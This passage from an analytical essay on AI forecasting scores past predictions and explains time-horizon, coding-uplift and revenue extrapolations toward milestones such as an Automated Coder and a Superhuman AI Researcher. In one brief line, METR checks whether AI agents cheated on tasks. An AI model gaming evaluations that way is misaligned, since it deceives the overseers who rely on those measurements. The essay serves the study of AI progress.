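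The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also took place in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, including several on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual results.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
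| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress every time, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress on two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts were even more optimistic about both.

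Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but did not beat the algorithm either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to slow-moving trends and to unlikely events that didn't happen, so the algorithm may not do as well on AI, which was moving fast.

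### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey had better results. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, most of them recruited through its newsletter and X posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they expected it far sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

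| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer-use tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
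| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the median benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were clearly too low. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath had jumped when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and some forecasters may have relied on the older scores of 55% and 2%.

Revenue was harder to forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which even from the correct figure would have given at most $19.2 billion, and it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better partly because they had better data to extrapolate. A dollar amount is as easy to check as a test score, so a precisely defined milestone can't alone explain the difference.

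The same people also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scorers judged that all three happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework, which is a risk with any milestone defined by the company being judged.

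### The expert panel's first results

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, made its first forecasts in mid-2025. Todd joined in August, and in October 2026 he scored several of his own forecasts and those of the panel's main groups. AI had already passed most of the forecasts for the end of 2026.

| Question | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
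| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of each group | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

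The panel greatly underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a test with problems that can take a mathematics PhD student several days. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate the test by the end of 2030. Todd had forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and AI reached 94% more than three years before then.

The AI Digest's respondents had forecast the same test almost perfectly. About eight months before Todd joined LEAP, they predicted 40% for the end of 2025, while he predicted 32% for the end of 2026. Both forecasts had a well-defined target, so the difference must come from the forecasters and how they extrapolated, or from luck. The AI Digest's respondents weren't reliably better, since their revenue forecast was off by almost half.

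The panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, while panelists were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by over 80% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, seemed on track in October.

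The medians also hide a lot of variation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts is each person's own uncertainty and the other half is disagreement between people. If the two halves are equal, the panel's combined forecast has a spread about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's, so someone who adopted one expert's range would be more confident than the panel as a whole. A result well above the median may also be close to what some panelists predicted, so an inaccurate median doesn't mean that everyone forecast badly.

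### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. Researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054, but it solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic than the surveyed researchers. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

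Some people overestimated progress. The blogger jessicata records in *2025 in AI predictions* that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, but none did. The table gives the squared error for each of these forecasts, a measure on which a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
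|---|---|---|---|
| McLau: during 2025 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Todd: by the end of 2027 | 7% | Yes | 0.86 |
| LEAP's median expert: by 2027 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| LEAP's median expert: by 2030 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| LEAP's median expert: by 2040 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The forecasts in the last three rows are parts of one belief about one event, but their scores range from poor to good. An organizer who asked only about 2040 would report that the panel had done well. McLau expected the event too soon and Todd expected it too late, but McLau's score for 2027 is better because his wrong forecast, 60%, was less confident than Todd's, 7%.

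Median dates can exaggerate how much forecasters disagree about the next few years. The survey's median of 2054 makes the researchers' forecast look much later than Todd's. But if their forecast followed an exponential curve with that median, it would give AI about a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, the same as his.

The target was unusually clear, because mathematicians had written out the problems and a proof can be checked. "Substantially assist" is less precise, but the looser wording made the panel's milestone easier to reach, so it doesn't justify the low probabilities. Forecasting was difficult because nobody knew how hard the problems would be for AI. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

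Armstrong and Sotala had described this difficulty in 2012. They distinguished progress that needs only more work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs new insight, which they can't. One of their examples of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. Although the problem is clearly stated, they wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem, and that anyone who did would need much wider error bars.

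Even so, a few forecasters got close. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted world-class AI mathematicians within about a year. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. One correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, particularly when many people were making bold predictions about AI.

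The rules for resolving a question also affect when forecasts can be scored. Todd expects that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so a question that resolved only when the official prize was awarded would stay open for that long. Forecasters would learn from the result in the meantime, but their scores would not reflect it until the question closed.

### Predictions that came too early

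Leaders of AI companies have mostly been too optimistic. In late 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata grades both as false or mostly false by their deadlines and finds that most of the collected predictions about 2025 were too optimistic. She also warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect rapid progress.

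AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct: that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Musk's and Amodei's predictions and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", so its one-in-five score can't be a fair estimate of how often people are right about AI.

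Vague wording made several of these verdicts doubtful. Commenters on jessicata's list disagreed about whether Amodei meant lines of code or some measure of useful work. The Ledger also counts a 2016 prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as a miss. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new radiologists. The Ledger graded this by employment, and the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes Hinton's advice on training, but it doesn't show whether the best AI could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021.

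Todd thinks the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that when they expected an event in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well. That range is wide, and Musk's prediction is so vague that it is hard to say even now whether it has come true.

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check because Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each quantity, with 50% meaning that it moved half as fast as in the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. With more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

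At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after publication. Some quantities grew faster than in the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though its timeline was too fast overall.

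However, the pace score doesn't measure calibration. *AI 2027* described the scenario its authors thought most likely, and Todd notes that this came earlier than their median forecast. Forecasters who give a long tail of late dates should expect events to run slower than their most likely scenario more than half the time. Testing the authors' calibration would require scoring the probabilities they gave, not the scenario.

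### Whether forecasters have learned

So far, defining a target has not made forecasters well calibrated about AI. Most of the tournament's participants and LEAP's panelists gave low probabilities to what happened, even though their questions were clear. But precise questions made the direction of the error obvious within a year or two, and there are some signs that people adjusted.

Steinhardt's first contest affected later forecasts. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited its results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%. They raised their forecasts after Google's Minerva model lifted the record from 7% to 50%, but not by enough, and they gave the eventual score a probability of just 9.3%. The Hypermind forecasters, who had the most direct feedback, underestimated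 progress again on MMLU.

Steinhardt's own second-round forecasts were good, but when he reviewed his reasoning, he found errors that had partly canceled out. He had assumed that new models would be larger but forgotten that companies would also train them on more data, and he had not considered that a new system might be worse in some respects. With only two results, flawed reasoning can easily produce a good score.

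Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He had also been thinking about progress in percentage points. If scores double at a steady rate, a forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 4% should expect 10% to become 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then improved. His prediction about METR's time horizon supports this. But he also expected the leading companies to have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high, so he could have overcorrected.

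LEAP's panelists as a group changed less. By April 2026 they had seen AI exceed many of their earlier forecasts, yet the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise only from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is about one doubling every seven months, but METR reported a full doubling within three weeks. Some panelists could have seen the new result before they answered.

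The panel's broader views provide better evidence of adjustment. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Superforecasters had been the more pessimistic group in the 2022 tournament, so we would expect their views to change more if they had learned from it. But the two groups of superforecasters aren't identical, and nobody can score the ratings until 2040, and perhaps not even then.

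Whether forecasters learn also depends on having a test that lasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks "often saturate within two years of release". With FrontierMath at 94%, forecasters who have just learned how fast its scores rise can't apply that lesson to the same test, and have to guess whether scores on the next one will rise as fast.

### Many misses, few independent results

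Todd's article, the tournament and LEAP together contain perhaps twenty cases in which people underestimated AI. Most of these cases have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence of bias than twenty independent errors would be. AI progress sped up after 2024, and the same few companies and methods produced the gains in mathematics, programming and revenue. Anyone who had expected slower progress would have underestimated all three.

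If the four AI results from the tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. If the results depended entirely on the same progress, the chance could be as high as the one they gave the least likely result, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. A miss at 1 in 12 could be ordinary bad luck. The superforecasters' miss is harder to explain that way, but it is much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four separate failures would be.

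Statisticians have a simple formula for this loss of information. If *n* results have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is about as informative as this number of independent results:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty results with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about four independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to slightly less than two, and even a thousand results would not bring the number above two. These values are illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation between AI milestones. Asking more questions about the same year adds little, and scoring the same kinds of question over several years would help more. If AI progress slowed down in 2027, for example, forecasters who had learned to expect faster progress might go from underestimating it to overestimating it.

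Accuracy on milestones has not so far shown whose longer-range forecasts to believe. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well overall. The group expecting it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. People can agree that benchmark scores will rise quickly but disagree about how much those scores reveal about general AI. Epoch AI describes this as a central disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects a much longer wait. The tournament's organizers likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100.

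The evidence includes no fair comparison of precise and vague forecasts. Company leaders made most of the vague predictions and were usually too early, while panelists made most of the precise ones and were usually too late. The difference could come from the wording, the people, or their reasons for making predictions in public. Researchers could test the effect of wording by randomly assigning members of one panel to precise or vague versions of the same near-term questions and having independent judges decide how the vague ones turned out. They could also send only half of the panelists their scores after each round. If that half became better calibrated and the other didn't, the improvement could be attributed to feedback from milestones. Without such a comparison, any improvement in later forecasts might be due to AI becoming easier to predict or everyone reading the same news.

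## Models that extrapolate to a defined milestone

Some forecasters build a model whose steps other people can inspect, whereas survey respondents and panelists can give a date without explaining how they reached it. The forecasters choose something measurable, fit its past trend, decide what level counts as the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Since 2025, a common choice of measure has been METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

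If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the calculation takes one line:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success for Anthropic's Mythos model. If a milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow to 645 times its current length, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, the wait would be 37 months, until June 2029. The table gives the wait in months under other assumptions.

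| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 23 | 32 | 40 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 37 | 51 | 65 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 44 | 60 | 76 |

These figures only illustrate the method. Newer models have probably passed 3.1 hours, but a new starting value changes the arrival date only if the horizon has grown faster or slower than assumed. If the horizon has doubled every four months since May, it is now about 10 hours, so the remaining wait is seven months shorter and the arrival date is still June 2029.

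Tripling the requirement adds only 1.6 doublings, or six to eleven months in the table. The doubling time matters more, and it depends on which years the forecaster fits the trend to. METR's original estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, a doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of AI companies' computing power. That slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026, when METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

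### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from three collections. Two of them, HCAST and RE-Bench, contain longer problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR added the third, a set of short software tasks, so it could also measure models from before 2023.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated.

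METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with *h* = 12 hours and *k* = 2/3 would succeed on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 1.5-hour tasks, and 20% of 96-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is eight times its 80% horizon, so a milestone defined by a time horizon has to specify the success rate.

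The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A system can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

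METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do all the work that people do in an eight-hour day. The people METR hires know as little about a project as a new employee would, so an experienced employee might finish the same task much sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and a program can grade them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole. An AI with a one-year horizon on these tasks might therefore do much less than an employer expects from a year's work.

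### Extrapolating beyond the longest tasks

A horizon is hard to measure when AI systems can do nearly all of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the new collection as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A requirement of one work-year is 125 times that limit, so a forecaster who uses it has to assume the trend continues for seven doublings beyond the range METR could reliably measure.

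A precise target can give a forecaster early feedback, but that feedback can be very uncertain, as Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows. On January 14 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster recent growth and forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, and ten months before her deadline, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) judged this much too conservative because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The lower end would mean almost no progress since January, and the upper end would already exceed her 80th percentile for December.

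Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people. In the example of a one-year requirement, a 10% change in a four-month doubling time moves the date by less than four months, and a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves it by about five months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and so make AI progress look slower than it is.

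Extrapolating a steady doubling time also means assuming that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length, except between two and thirty minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who includes the years when AI systems crossed this easy stretch may predict later doublings too early. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so the shape of a trend partly depends on the chosen scale. That is a good reason to distrust distant extrapolations, but such a measure can still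 help forecast the next doubling or two.

The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and AI companies can train models directly on such problems. In November METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that in one task AI models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

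*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag behind the extrapolation by about 20 months if both doubled every four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew more slowly than that, in which case the lag would keep increasing. But he estimated the METR figures from a different index of AI capability, so the conversion could explain some of the gap.

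### The Automated Coder and the April revisions

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate version of this calculation to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers. Its model tracks effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for software improvements. The forecasters estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute and choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that horizon. In the model, AI helps with AI research, so progress speeds up as the milestone approaches.

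*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the inputs in April. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR's expanded task set showed a faster trend and the newest models continued it. He also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

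The steady-trend formula roughly shows how much each change mattered. With the table's starting value of 3.1 hours, the two changes together shorten the wait from 60 months to 37. The shorter doubling time accounts for 14 to 16 of those 23 months, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. A reader who accepts METR's trend but still thinks an Automated Coder needs a three-year horizon can restore that assumption and recalculate the date, which would be impossible with a bare forecast of "AGI by 2028".

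The shorter doubling time had stronger support than the lower requirement, because new measurements backed it. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement to one year because he was impressed by Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give no calculation showing why it should be one year instead of two years or six months. They also mention evidence that the formula does not directly use, such as the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion a year, and the views of researchers at AI companies, who still expected automated AI research even sooner.

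The assumption that progress will speed up also matters. When Kokotajlo made his April forecast, the record at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. If it doubled steadily every four months, it would reach one work-year in about 42 months, in the autumn of 2029. His median was more than a year earlier, and most of that difference presumably comes from the acceleration built into the model. Two people who agree on METR's data and on the requirement could still get very different dates if they disagree about how much progress will speed up.

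### Coding speed-ups and revenue

By August, Lifland and colleagues had lost some confidence in the time horizon. They wrote that no one knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They kept it as a forecasting method but added two others, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

They prefer the coding speed-up, or "uplift". An uplift of 2 means that engineers with AI produce as much code in a given time as they would in twice that time without it. AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, uplift minus 1:

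months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The group's full model implies a required uplift of 32 in the median case, but using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. Most of the uncertainty here is in the current uplift, as the next table shows. Each row assumes a required uplift of 20 and a five-month doubling time.

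| Current uplift | Source of the estimate | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR thought its figures were too low, since programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their speed-up. Estimates of the milestone's date based on these sources range from September 2027 to spring 2030, before allowing for uncertainty in the doubling time. Lifland and colleagues concede that the time horizon is easier to measure, but they accept some loss of rigor to use a measure more closely tied to the milestone.

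The growth rate estimated from the employee surveys is also sensitive to judgment. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher whose subjective sense was that growth was slower.

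For the revenue method, the group estimates how the leading AI company's revenue rises with its models' capabilities and guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder, a figure the milestone's definition does not determine. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current growth rate of five to seven times a year. At that rate, each further tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to check, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power companies reserve for customers.

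All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and the methods share the rest of the model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

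The three forecasters' final dates also include adjustments made outside the model.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly harder milestone. His own date was 2030, and by August he thought it looked better than the model's. Halstead's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart despite using the same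 milestone and model structure, and in this case readers can see which inputs and adjustments differ.

### The November revision

The forecasts changed again less than three months later. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence from the company to estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

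All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development. This milestone is AI that would make human AI researchers obsolete. In August, Kokotajlo's median for it was around the end of 2028. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
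|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

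The last method uses the surprise to judge which of the model's simulations match reality. That works if the model's structure is right, but the surprise is also evidence that it isn't. The model gave the acceleration a 4% chance. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the acceleration a 30% chance. They should now put the chance that the existing model is badly wrong at 65%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

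The group names METR's report as the largest single influence on this revision. Outsiders can't fully check that report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Several methods in the table also depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes. In this case, those institutions would need access to the evidence METR saw.

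Changing the main milestone also makes the group's record harder to follow. The April and August updates focused on the Automated Coder, while the November update focused on a later stage. To see how far the forecasts moved, readers have to compare the same milestone across all three updates, not the years in the headlines.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built an earlier model with a broader target, transformative AI. To forecast when it would arrive, she first estimated how much computing power it would take to train. She based this estimate on comparisons with biology, called anchors, including the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up and the computation evolution needed to produce human brains. She then estimated when someone could afford enough computing power, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient training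 methods.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and by 2026 she was forecasting the self-sufficient AI population instead. Transformative AI has not clearly arrived, so it is too early to judge even the first date, but several of her inputs could be checked. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of *AI 2027* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the cost of computing power. But she had expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had based the 30% estimate mainly on a single paper about progress on one image-recognition system.

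If software progress improves training efficiency by 30% a year, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient after five years, compared with 243 times at 200% a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose transformative AI needs a million times today's effective compute, and spending and chips together triple the available computing power each year. Effective compute would reach that level in about ten years at the slower rate of software progress and in just over six at the faster rate.

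Cotra's target was much vaguer than the Automated Coder, yet people could still find the input that had gone wrong because the model was written down. A narrower milestone makes the requirement easier to test. If METR measures a horizon of one work-year at 80% success and the leading AI company still can't do without its engineers, Kokotajlo's requirement was too low, and he could learn that within a few years. A biological anchor could fail in the same way, but people would first have to agree that the resulting AI was not transformative.

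## Whether milestones reduce the chance of a sudden arrival

The AI Futures Project expects AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, and thinks AI better than top experts at almost everything could follow before 2028. Most people would call that sudden, but they might mean different things by the word. AI systems might become far more capable within a few months. Test scores might jump even though the underlying ability had been improving steadily. Or steady progress might surprise people because they weren't measuring it, or because the company measuring it kept the results private.

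Milestones can directly reduce false jumps and surprise, since forecasters can choose better tests and run them more often. But milestones can make a real jump less likely only if people act on them, because measuring AI does not slow it down.

### Steady progress on a pass/fail test

Suppose an AI system has to get all 100 steps of a software project right to finish it, and its developers halve its per-step error rate every six months. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing is (1 − error rate)¹⁰⁰.

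| Month | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
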